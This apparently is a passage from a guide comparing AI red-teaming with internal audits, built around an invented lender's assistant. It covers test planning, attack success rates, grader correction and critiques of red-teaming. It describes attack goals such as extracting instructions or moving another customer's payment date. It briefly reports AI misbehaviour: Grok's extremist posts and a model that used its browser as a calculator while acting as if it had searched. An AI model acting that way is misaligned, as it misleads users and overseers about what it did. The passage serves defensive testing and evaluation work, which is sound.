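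A red team has an agreed scope and can list what it tried, including failed attempts. In a bug bounty, by contrast, a company pays outsiders for each valid fault they report. The participants choose what to examine, so a month without reports may only mean that nobody looked for faults.

Ordinary quality testing checks that the assistant does what the lender wants, such as quoting the right interest rate, while a red team looks for things it can do that the lender doesn't want. People often blur this distinction. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to calling all kinds of AI testing "red-teaming". It describes red-teaming as one phase of a broader process and warns that a legal requirement based on such a loose term would be open to many interpretations.

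### Planning an exercise on the assistant

Suppose the lender decides to red-team its assistant, which can now look up balances and move payment dates. Microsoft's team recommends starting with the possible harms and working backwards to the ways someone could cause them. The lender's list might include these:

- Leaked data: the assistant reveals one customer's balance to another.
- Harmful advice: it tells a borrower in difficulty that missing a payment has no consequences.
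- Unauthorised action: it moves a payment date without the account holder's request.
- Unequal treatment: it gives less helpful answers to customers who write in poor English.

The testers then consider who might cause each harm. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests inventing typical users and discussing them with the system's managers, risk staff and experts in the business. The lender might imagine a fraudster with a stolen phone, a bored teenager, an employee looking up a neighbour, and a customer who has just lost a job. The customer belongs on the list despite meaning no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful reply is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to produce it. In some of their exercises, testers posed as people who were grieving or thinking of self-harm, to see how a chatbot responded.

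Next, a senior manager approves a document that names the parts of the system to attack, the dates, the accounts to use, the actions that are off limits and the person to call if something breaks. The lender can't give permission on the vendor's behalf, so it also has to check the vendor's terms, which may restrict such testing or limit the number of requests. If it hires an outside firm, the Japanese institute advises a contract that covers confidential information and forbids subcontracting. The testers should be independent of the manager responsible for the assistant, though that manager has to explain how it works. Seven of the 15 steps in the institute's process come before the attacks begin.

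The lender must also decide how much to tell the testers. They know nothing about the inside of the system in a black-box test, some details in a grey-box test, and all of them in a white-box test. Black-box testing is usually the only option for the vendor's model, but the lender can share full details of its own instructions, filters and tools. A black-box test is closest to an outsider's attack, but testers who have only a few days may use most of them finding out what the lender's staff could have explained in an hour. The lender could combine the two approaches by giving testers the code for the payment tool and two customer accounts, so that they can try to reach one account from the other.

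### Making and grading the attempts

In manual testing, a person talks to the assistant, reads each reply and decides what to try next. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that use a model's internal calculations to construct an attack, and sometimes better. Real attackers also tend to choose whatever is easy. The most effective attempts often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system, so testers need some imagination.

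Automated testing can try more attacks than manual testing. Software can send thousands of stored prompts, or a second AI model can write new ones to pursue a goal the testers set. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests running the stored prompts first to find out which general types of attack have any effect. Experts then check the results by hand and design attacks specific to the system. The manual check is needed because automated tools report many false successes. At the lender, for example, software might flag every reply containing an account number, even when the customer had typed in their own.

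The institute also distinguishes three stages at which an attempt can fail. A filter may stop the harmful request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse it, or a later check may block the result. Recording the stage helps the lender see how many working protections it has. If the model complies every time and only the final check prevents a leak, one mistake in that check would expose customers' data.

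A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers have to decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attempt. The share of attempts that succeed is called the attack success rate. Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times when testing it for gender bias. A failure that happens 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent tries (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), compared with a 2% chance in a single try.

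Some grading is easy to automate. If each test account has an unusual invented balance, such as £4,317.29, software can search the replies for that number. It can also recognise obvious abuse. Advice is harder to judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models grade simple matters such as hate speech well but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, for which the team brought in experts. The lender would need someone who knows the rules on late payments to check whether a fluent, sympathetic answer is correct.

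### From a finding to a repeatable test

The testers' report gives the attempts, the replies, the conditions and the likely damage to the system. The manager responsible for the assistant adds the likely damage to customers and the business. Together they can rank the findings, as in this invented example:

| Finding | Successful attempts | Worst consequence | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
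| Moves a payment date on someone else's account | 3 of 50 | Missed payment and a damaged credit record | Critical | Make the tool reject any account except the logged-in customer's |
| Says that missing a payment has no consequences | 11 of 50 | Customers fall further into debt | High | Send questions about missed payments to staff |
| Reveals its written instructions | 40 of 50 | An attacker learns how the system works | Medium | Remove anything confidential from the instructions |
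| Makes a rude joke about the lender | 20 of 50 | Embarrassment | Low | Adjust the instructions |

The most frequent failure, disclosing information, ranks only third because it does no immediate harm. It still needs fixing, because the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that attackers can use such disclosures to prepare more serious attacks.

The fixes also differ in strength. Once the payment tool checks who is logged in, the model can't use it to change a stranger's account, whatever a user writes, whereas new instructions or filters only make a failure less likely. The institute recommends fixing urgent faults in stages, so the lender might switch off the payment tool the same day, restrict it to small changes the following week and rebuild it after that.

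The testers then repeat the original attempts under the same conditions and add variations, in case the developers have blocked only one wording. They should also check that the assistant still helps ordinary customers, since it could pass every attack test by refusing to discuss payments at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a fix can introduce new risks, and favour several rounds of attack and repair over one.

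Finally, the lender can turn each successful attack into a test that runs automatically. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* describes this as part of its newer, eight-phase *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says that teams add successful attacks to the checks that run when developers change the software, and pair each attack with a way of detecting it in use. The lender would also want to run these tests whenever the vendor changes its model. The tests show whether an old fault has returned but can't find new ones, so they don't replace the next red-teaming exercise.

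### Testing a system that customers are using

Testers can attack the live assistant or a copy of it, which developers call a staging environment. The copy is safer to attack, but it may behave differently, for instance because it uses another version of the vendor's model or a dummy payment tool. The lender could try the dangerous attacks on the copy, then repeat a few harmless ones on the live system to check that they work there too.

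Customers use the live assistant during testing, and thousands of automated prompts could slow it down or use up the lender's quota of requests from the vendor, so the testers need to cap their request rate and work at a quiet time of day. They should use accounts for invented people, because a successful attack on a real account would disclose a real customer's finances. If real data appears anyway, the testers should stop, keep only what they need as evidence, and tell the person named in the plan. If the lender uses conversations to retrain or adjust the assistant, it also has to exclude the test conversations.

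A red-teaming exercise can set off many security alerts, so the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests asking for some of them to be suppressed. But it also wants the report to state whether the operator detected the successful attacks, and the operator can't detect attacks when the alerts are off. The lender could keep the alerts on for part of the exercise and tell only a few senior staff about it. Those staff would need a way to recognise the test accounts in the logs. Otherwise, if a real attacker appeared during the exercise, they would assume it was the red team.

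Testing an assistant that can take actions is riskier than testing one that only replies, because a change it makes, such as to a payment date, remains after the test. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists extra threats to agents, including diversion from their goals, unauthorised use of tools, corruption of memory that lasts between sessions, and problems that spread from one agent to another. Before the exercise, the lender should restrict the payment tool to test accounts where it can, and agree with the testers that everyone stops if a real account changes. Afterwards, the testers reverse every change, clear anything the assistant has stored, close their accounts and restore any defences that staff relaxed for the test. They also need to keep the report secure, because it lists attacks that work.

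### Red-teaming at Microsoft

Microsoft has published one of the fullest accounts of red-teaming inside a company. By October 2024 its red team had carried out more than 80 exercises covering over 100 generative AI products. These included standalone models and complete systems such as assistants and plug-ins. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security. As Microsoft began connecting language models to other software, the team spent more time on harmful content but kept looking for conventional security faults.

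The team had too many products to test purely by hand, so it built a free tool, PyRIT, to generate prompts, run attacks and score replies. People still choose which risks to test, design attacks on whole systems and judge the difficult cases, some of which require cultural knowledge. When the team tested a family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, safeguards trained only in English worked surprisingly well in the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data, or where people have different ideas of what is harmful.

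Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. This keeps the testers from assessing their own fixes, but their work has no effect unless a product team acts on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report the total number of faults the team found or the share that product teams fixed. Their account is good evidence of how a large, well-funded team works, but weak evidence of how much safer the products became. They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, and don't claim that red-teaming can make a system secure.

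### What practitioners in China described

Smaller organisations may have less freedom to report bad news. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work on generative AI, including staff testers, contractors, engineers who tested alongside their main job, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience.

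One participant's routine was to read about new threats, plan tests with colleagues, run them, write up the results and propose improvements. Several people both attacked a system and helped to defend it. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of forbidden keywords between them and checked whether an automatic commenting system used any. Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on those available, which they found inaccurate or poorly suited to their work.

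Much of the trouble came from starting late. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding causes delays and expensive changes. One tester recalled the boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win. Another helped find a way to pause the sensors feeding a weather prediction system. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders could not fix the fault.

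Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They also describe organisations that tested only enough to satisfy regulators. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst offender. Elsewhere, testers knew the developers' methods so well that they looked for faults only where the developers expected them. Few participants drew on research with users, and several gave only vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

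The work can also harm the people who do it. Testers described reading or labelling disturbing material with little support except from colleagues. One said managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. By contrast, a team testing a therapy chatbot arranged for human counsellors to help any test users who showed signs of distress.

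These interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found participants through social networks and personal referrals, all of them worked in China, and five of the 15 in the main study were university researchers. But the lender's testers could face similar pressures. If the manager who promised the assistant by June also controls the red team's budget, the testers have a reason to find only small problems. Internal auditors could check for this by comparing the testers' original notes with the final report and asking who approved each deletion.

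### Whether testing stops at the model

Majumdar and colleagues think that much AI red-teaming is too narrow. In their view, a practice that began as critical thinking about plans has become a search for flaws in individual models. Testers collect bad replies from a chatbot and neglect the software around it, the people who use it and the decisions that led someone to build it. They want red teams to ask what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions.

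Their alternative has two levels. Micro-level red-teaming tests the model, much as teams do now. Macro-level red-teaming covers seven stages of a system's life: first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During maintenance, it would examine whether staff could spot a gradual decline, and at retirement, what happens to the stored data. Findings would pass between the levels, so a weakness in the model could lead the organisation to reconsider where it uses that model.

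Guidance from earlier in 2025 already answers part of this criticism. OWASP and the Japan AI Safety Institute both tell testers to examine the whole system. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the other components will miss real weaknesses. The criticism that red-teaming stops at the model applies more to Ofcom's description than to these three sources. However, by "system" the three mostly mean the technology, its users and the staff who respond to attacks, whereas Majumdar and colleagues also want testers to challenge a project's purpose and the incentives of the people running it. The Chinese interviews support Majumdar and colleagues on timing, since a team that arrives after the software is finished will struggle to question its design.

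One objection to such a broad scope is that a red team that reviews the business case, the data, staff incentives and the retirement plan is doing much of the work of an impact assessment and an internal audit. As the term broadens, a company also reveals less by announcing that it has red-teamed a product, which was CSET's complaint. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge practical problems too. Their scheme would need tools that don't yet exist and a lot of coordination between departments, and methods from computer security may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour depends on chance and on people.

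Both kinds of question matter at the lender, but different people may be better placed to answer them. Testers can find out whether a stranger can get the assistant to move someone's payment date. The risk function should decide whether to let the assistant move payment dates at all, preferably before anyone builds the tool.

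## What the results of each can show

Suppose the lender's auditors read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no improper disclosures. In the same week, a red team takes an afternoon to get the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. These findings are compatible because the auditors sampled ordinary use to estimate how often the assistant fails customers, while the red team searched for a failure and proved that at least one exists.

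When auditors judge how a model behaves, they usually generalise from a sample, but red-teamers traditionally don't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes much red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which turns up examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. If testers can reproduce one leak, the claim that the assistant can't leak is false, however many other conversations are harmless. But the lender can't tell from that leak whether customers will run into it once in 50 conversations or once in 50 million.

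### What a clean sample rules out

If 300 sampled conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An assistant that fails in a share p of conversations has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the sample size.

The bound is a ceiling, and the true rate may be zero. But if the assistant handled 100,000 conversations a day, the clean sample would still be compatible with 1,000 failures a day. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean trials it takes to do better:

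| Failure rate to rule out | Clean random trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1 |

People can read 299 conversations. For 29,956 the lender would need software to grade them, and the software makes mistakes of its own.

Kaur doesn't conclude that clean results are worthless. A sample of a few hundred trials is good evidence about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. If the question is whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 trials favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Even a run with one failure favours it by about 7 to 1, because a system with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

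The calculation also assumes that the auditors chose the conversations at random from the use they want to describe. If they pick conversations that led to complaints, they will probably find more faults, but the bound no longer holds. An old sample is also weaker evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that its rate often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI, where they work, was also adjusting the models' instructions then, which may explain some of the variation.

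A fraudster behaves differently from a randomly chosen customer of the lender. If an attack works 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), while a customer who happens to use the same wording once has a 1% chance. Real attackers also learn from each reply, so their later tries are usually better than their first.

### What failed attacks rule out

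If the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the same formula can't show that the assistant fails less than 1% of the time for ordinary users, because the testers picked the attempts. For example, the assistant might give wrong advice whenever someone mentions a joint account, which customers do every day but testers hunting for leaks may never do. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one mix of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for a different mix, unless something links the two.

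Attack prompts used in testing seem to differ from ordinary chatbot queries. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the attack prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts resemble real attacks.

Williams and colleagues took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared the resulting forecasts with forecasts from prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Forecasts from the hand-picked prompts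 were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

The random sample also led to a large error. The researchers used it to predict the rate of a fault they call "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. They also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million, which is a reason to keep the adversarial tests.

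A failed attack can be informative if the attackers are good. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The value of the result depends on how often such a campaign finds a fault in an unsafe system, compared with how often it reports one in an acceptable system. If those rates are 90% and 10%, finding nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. If they are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. These figures are Kaur's illustrations, and real teams rarely publish either rate. The lender could estimate the first rate by planting a fault in a copy of the assistant, for example by switching off the balance tool's identity check, and seeing whether testers who don't know about it find it.

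### What moves an attack success rate

An attack success rate is supposed to be a share of attempts, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually count goals instead. If testers try 20 goals 50 times each, a goal may count as reached when any one of its 50 attempts works. A bigger budget then raises the rate without any change in the system. For an attack that works 1% of the time:

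| Attempts per goal | Share of goals reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a real comparison. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival's. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study's own attack had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the rival's had one. They also asked a supposedly safe model 160 plain harmful questions, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. It complied with 83% of them at least once. An earlier study had reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 more elaborate attacks on that model, although with a slightly different grader.

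Very different faults can also produce the same average. A success rate of 1% per attempt could mean that attempts at every goal succeed 1% of the time, or that attempts at one goal in 100 always succeed. With 100 attempts at each goal, the testers would reach 63% of the goals in the first case and 1% in the second. The lender would want to know which fault it has, because a single flaw that can be exploited every time is probably easier to fix than a slight weakness everywhere.

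Readers can't always work out from the published figures how often a user would receive a harmful response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which recorded harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

Testers can also raise the rate by asking for things that aren't clearly harmful. The 160 questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly anyone would call harmful. Of ten questions about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The definition of failure also affects the rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that one model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses,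 while another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. The difference between their failure rates depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

### Correcting for the grader

Most red teams use software to grade large numbers of replies, and the software makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, long before language models:

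True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity marks 12% of attack attempts as successful. The corrected success rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. In 1,000 attempts, about 82 really succeeded, and the grader caught 74 of them. It also flagged 46 of the 918 failed attempts, for a total of 120 reported successes. More than a third of the reported successes are therefore false. If every attack had failed, this grader would still have marked about 5% as successful.

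The lender has to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 attempts, and labels for 100 real successes and 100 failed attacks, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 13%. Without the correction, the lender would have reported a range of about 10% to 14%, which is narrower and mostly too high. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so labelling more failed attacks would narrow the range the most.

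The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is poor, because it then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors. It can also mislead when a grader makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two systems both fail 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The grader reports a 60% failure rate for one system and 46% for the other, because most of its mistakes are false alarms on the first and missed failures on the second. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on exam questions and corrected both with error rates measured on only one of them. In one subject, the corrected results wrongly indicated, with high confidence, that the worse model was better. The lender would therefore need to recheck its grader on the new version's replies whenever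 the vendor changes the model.

Automated graders may be especially inaccurate when judging responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels on 6,642 responses from four attacked models and found that they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. However, the sample included only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The same graders would look better across all responses.

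Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable if they measure the same thing accurately. For the lender, that means using the same goals, attempts per goal and definition of success before and after a fix, and a grader whose errors it has checked on both versions. The lender also needs enough attempts. Kaur estimates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the red team moved a stranger's payment date three times in 50 attempts before a fix and once in 50 afterwards, the improvement could easily be luck, and reading the payment tool's code would be a faster way to find out whether the fix worked.

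### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 trials of a model typically produce no failures, but that this doesn't establish how often the model fails. Researchers have tried two ways of estimating the failure rate from small tests.

A question that gets a safe answer today may have a small chance of getting a dangerous one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that chance, p, for each question in a test, either by asking it many times or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model. They convert each chance into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. The points tend to lie near a straight line, which they extend to forecast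 how likely the worst question in a much larger set is to get a dangerous answer.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts like these are useful for planning but crude, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true risk of one in 100. Their forecasts for the worst question were too low about a third of the time, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error. They never forecast for a set more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and they assumed that live questions would resemble the test questions and that attackers wouldn't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that forecasts tend to be too low if live use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks.

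*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The researchers alter the internal workings of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This requires far fewer samples than using the original. A vendor could do this with its own model, but the lender has no access to the model's internal workings and would have to ask the vendor for the result.

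Both methods make a sample go further. Neither would find the joint-account problem if nobody had put joint accounts in the test.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

The best-known criticism of AI red-teaming comes from Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six exercises, five of them by AI companies and one at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

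1. People use "red-teaming" for many different activities, often with no clear scope.
2. Each exercise covers only some of the risks.
3. No standard says what the testers must report, so outsiders can't judge the work.
4. It is often unclear whether anyone fixed what the testers found.
5. A company that answers every safety concern with "we red-teamed it" is therefore offering reassurance in place of evidence.

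The first premise is true of the term, but a particular exercise can have a clear scope. The plan names the tools, accounts and harms, and the lender's managers know what the testers attacked even if the public doesn't.

Feffer and colleagues have good evidence that red-teaming's coverage is incomplete. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task kept returning to whatever was easy to break and left harder risks alone. An incomplete search can still be worth doing, though. Feffer and colleagues also report that in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Partial coverage undermines the claim that a system is safe, but it doesn't cast doubt on the faults that testers found.

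The lack of public reporting is partly excusable, because attackers can use a full report as a manual. Only half the exercises led to published specific examples. A company could still publish what it tested, how many attempts it made and what it left out without revealing any attacks. Kaur proposes a template along these lines and notes that laboratories already have most of the information. Internal auditors can read the full report whether or not it is published.

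The fourth premise seems the most damaging. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model, and Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the fixes were adequate. The best reply is that they had only public documents to go on, and companies rarely publish their repairs. They also found an exception in OpenAI, which changed ChatGPT after researchers showed that it could be made to reveal training data, but only once the researchers had published. Majumdar and colleagues, who favour red-teaming, agree that it becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process for turning findings into fixes.

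Feffer and colleagues' criticism holds for red-teaming used as a public assurance, which is the use they intend it to address. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Whether an exercise is just for show depends mostly on whether a bad result could have changed anything, such as a launch date or a tool's permissions.

### Are audits box-ticking?

Sceptics can make a similar criticism of audits. An organisation writes its own criteria, so it can choose ones it already meets. Its auditors work for the organisation they are judging, and they spend much of their time on documents that staff may have written for them. Over time, staff learn to aim at passing the audit, as happened at the online retailer in Ren and colleagues' interviews. On this view, an audit shows that the paperwork is in order but reveals little about the model.

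The complaint about criteria is the hardest to answer, because a lender that allows a 50% gap between predicted and actual defaults will almost always pass. The best reply is that a director or regulator can ask why a written limit is 50%, but can't challenge an unwritten sense that the model is fine. This works only if someone outside the product team reads the criteria.

Reading documents is only the start of an audit, which the complaint about documents overlooks. If a policy requires alarms to be investigated within ten days, auditors can check the dates in the log. The auditors discovered the collections team's use of the credit scores by comparing two sets of records. Red-teamers attacking the credit model would probably have missed both problems, because the software was doing what people had asked of it.

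Internal auditors have the advantages of access and a direct line to the board, but they are not fully independent because they still have an interest in avoiding conflict. Aiming to pass an audit is harmless if passing requires something worthwhile. For example, if a team investigates alarms on time only because auditors check, the alarms still get investigated. Criticism of the audits is justified when the criteria are easy and no audit that anyone remembers has changed a cut-off score, delayed a launch or even led to an awkward meeting.

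### Four hard cases

The vendor might replace the model behind the lender's assistant without telling anyone. This is a realistic worry. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because companies change them without notice. An audit months earlier could have found that the contract didn't require any warning and that the lender didn't record model versions, but it couldn't have found the new behaviour, which didn't exist yet. The first check that could is an automatic nightly run of old red-team attacks and ordinary questions. Within a day, it might show that an attack that used to fail now works. But a small rise in an already low failure rate would take thousands of trials to detect, and a new weakness could stay hidden until the next full red-teaming exercise.

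Suppose a lender's credit model approves too few young applicants who would have repaid. An audit is the better check for this bias. Fraudsters have no reason to exploit it, and each refused applicant sees only their own refusal. Auditors can find the gap in approval rates once enough people have applied, and the lender could run the same comparison on past applications before launch. To tell whether the model overstates young people's risk, however, auditors must wait to see which borrowers default. A red team could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in age. Different scores would prove that the model uses age, but even if the scores match, the model may still disadvantage young people through something that goes with age, such as a short payment history.

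An audit may consist only of reviewing a red-team exercise. The auditors confirm that the testers were independent, that the scope matched the plan and that someone signed off each fix, but they don't test the assistant themselves. This is a proper audit of the testing, and it could catch a finding in the testers' notes that is missing from the final report, but not a problem the testers missed. If the lender then says that it has both audited and red-teamed the assistant, it is counting one piece of evidence about the assistant's behaviour twice. With little extra work, the auditors could improve the audit by repeating a few of the attacks that the report lists as fixed. They would need to be tactful, since Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that treating a red-team exercise as an audit makes people less willing to talk about weaknesses.

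In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and loosened the limits on what it would say. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. In its public apology, xAI blamed a change to the code around the language model, which it said had been live for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and had made Grok likely to echo extremist posts by users. The company said the underlying model was not at fault, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem.

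A red team that had tried the updated Grok on a few dozen inflammatory posts before release would very likely have seen the problem within an hour. Auditors couldn't have predicted what Grok would say, but an earlier audit of xAI's process for changing Grok's instructions could have shown whether it required testing before release. Sampling Grok's replies after release would have revealed the problem only once the public had seen it, though perhaps in less than 16 hours. An annual audit or red-teaming exercise would have caught the problem only if it had fallen on the right day.

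## The people, tools and money each needs

The lender's auditors trace loan applications through old records, while its red team poses as fraudsters. Few people would be good at both jobs, and the teams also need different access, managers and software.

### Skills, size and access

An auditor of the credit model needs to know enough statistics to check a calibration table and enough law to know what the lender must do, and needs the patience to compare dates in two sets of logs. A red-teamer needs to know how language models fail and how ordinary software breaks, since the payment tool may be the weakest part of the assistant. Red teams also need people who know the business. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes red-teaming in industry as increasingly shared among policy analysts, domain experts and product managers as well as AI researchers. Some of them don't know the technical vocabulary,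 and they have to divide their time between red-teaming and product releases.

Most internal audit teams are small. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, a survey of 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025, reports an average of 7.7 full-time-equivalent staff in organisations with up to 5,000 employees. They audit everything from payroll to fraud controls. On average, audit leaders planned to give 9% of their audit plan to cybersecurity and 8% to other IT, and the survey does not report AI separately. If staff time is split the same way, a team of 7.7 has about 1.3 people for all of its IT and cybersecurity audits.

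Red teams also tend to be small. Of the 13 people who told Ren and colleagues their team's size, ten worked in teams of ten or fewer. One team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior testers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers.

Heads of audit usually have a stronger position in the organisation than red-teamers do. In the Pulse survey, 85% of them answered to an audit committee, board or similar body, and in financial services 95% did. Several of the red-teamers in China answered to managers who wanted the product to pass.

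| | Internal audit | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Statistics, lending rules, interviewing, tracing records | Language models, software security, knowledge of fraud and of customers |
| Access | Permission to read records across the organisation | Permission to attack, test accounts, a copy of the system |
| Best reporting line | The board or its audit committee | Someone other than the manager responsible for the product |
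| Suitable outside help | An audit firm with a statistician | A security firm that has tested AI systems |

Both teams also need time and help from the people whose work they are checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors of the leading AI companies have enough computing power to run and repeat tests, tools for inspecting logs and governance records, and technical support from the company. The lender's auditors need much less computing power, but an engineer who takes three weeks to answer a question would delay them just as badly.

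### Why auditors need independence and red-teamers need ideas

Independence from the model's developers matters more for auditors than for red-teamers. Anyone can repeat a successful attack, so if a developer gets the assistant to reveal a stranger's balance, the finding is as sound as an outsider's. An audit conclusion is harder to check. The board won't reread 60 loan files, so it has to trust the auditors' judgement about what to sample, which explanations to accept and how serious a fault is. Someone who built the model has a reason to be lenient in these judgements.

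Red-teamers need more imagination than auditors do. Auditors agree most of their criteria in advance, but a red team has no such list, and testers who try only published attacks will mostly find faults that the developers have already fixed. A manager in Ren and colleagues' study told testers to use their imaginations for this reason.

Independence becomes important to a red team when it finds nothing. The lender then needs to know whether the testers tried hard.

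Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence. Two of the testers who told Ren and colleagues about pressure to let the defenders win worked for outsourcing firms. An audit firm hoping for next year's contract could feel similar pressure. It would help if the lender's board or risk function chose and paid the firm and the contract let it report to them directly.

### When a small organisation has neither

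*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations adopting generative AI lack the expertise, people and time for rigorous red-teaming. It adds that a company that adapts a model to its own business can create faults that only a test designed for that business would find. A small lender that adapts a vendor's model therefore can't rely entirely on the vendor's tests.

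Suppose the lender has 40 employees and no auditors. A finance manager who did not help build the models could check the list of AI systems, the access rights and the complaints. Checking calibration and approval gaps takes more skill, so the lender could hire a statistician or an audit firm for that. For red-teaming, it could give two customer-service employees an afternoon, two test accounts and a list of things the assistant must never do, since they know what customers ask and which answers would harm customers. The lender could save its money for hiring a security firm to examine the payment tool, where a fault could do the most damage.

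These checks are weaker than a full audit or red-team exercise, and the lender shouldn't describe them as either. They would still have a good chance of catching an assistant that reveals balances to anyone who asks.

### The strain of testing for harmful material

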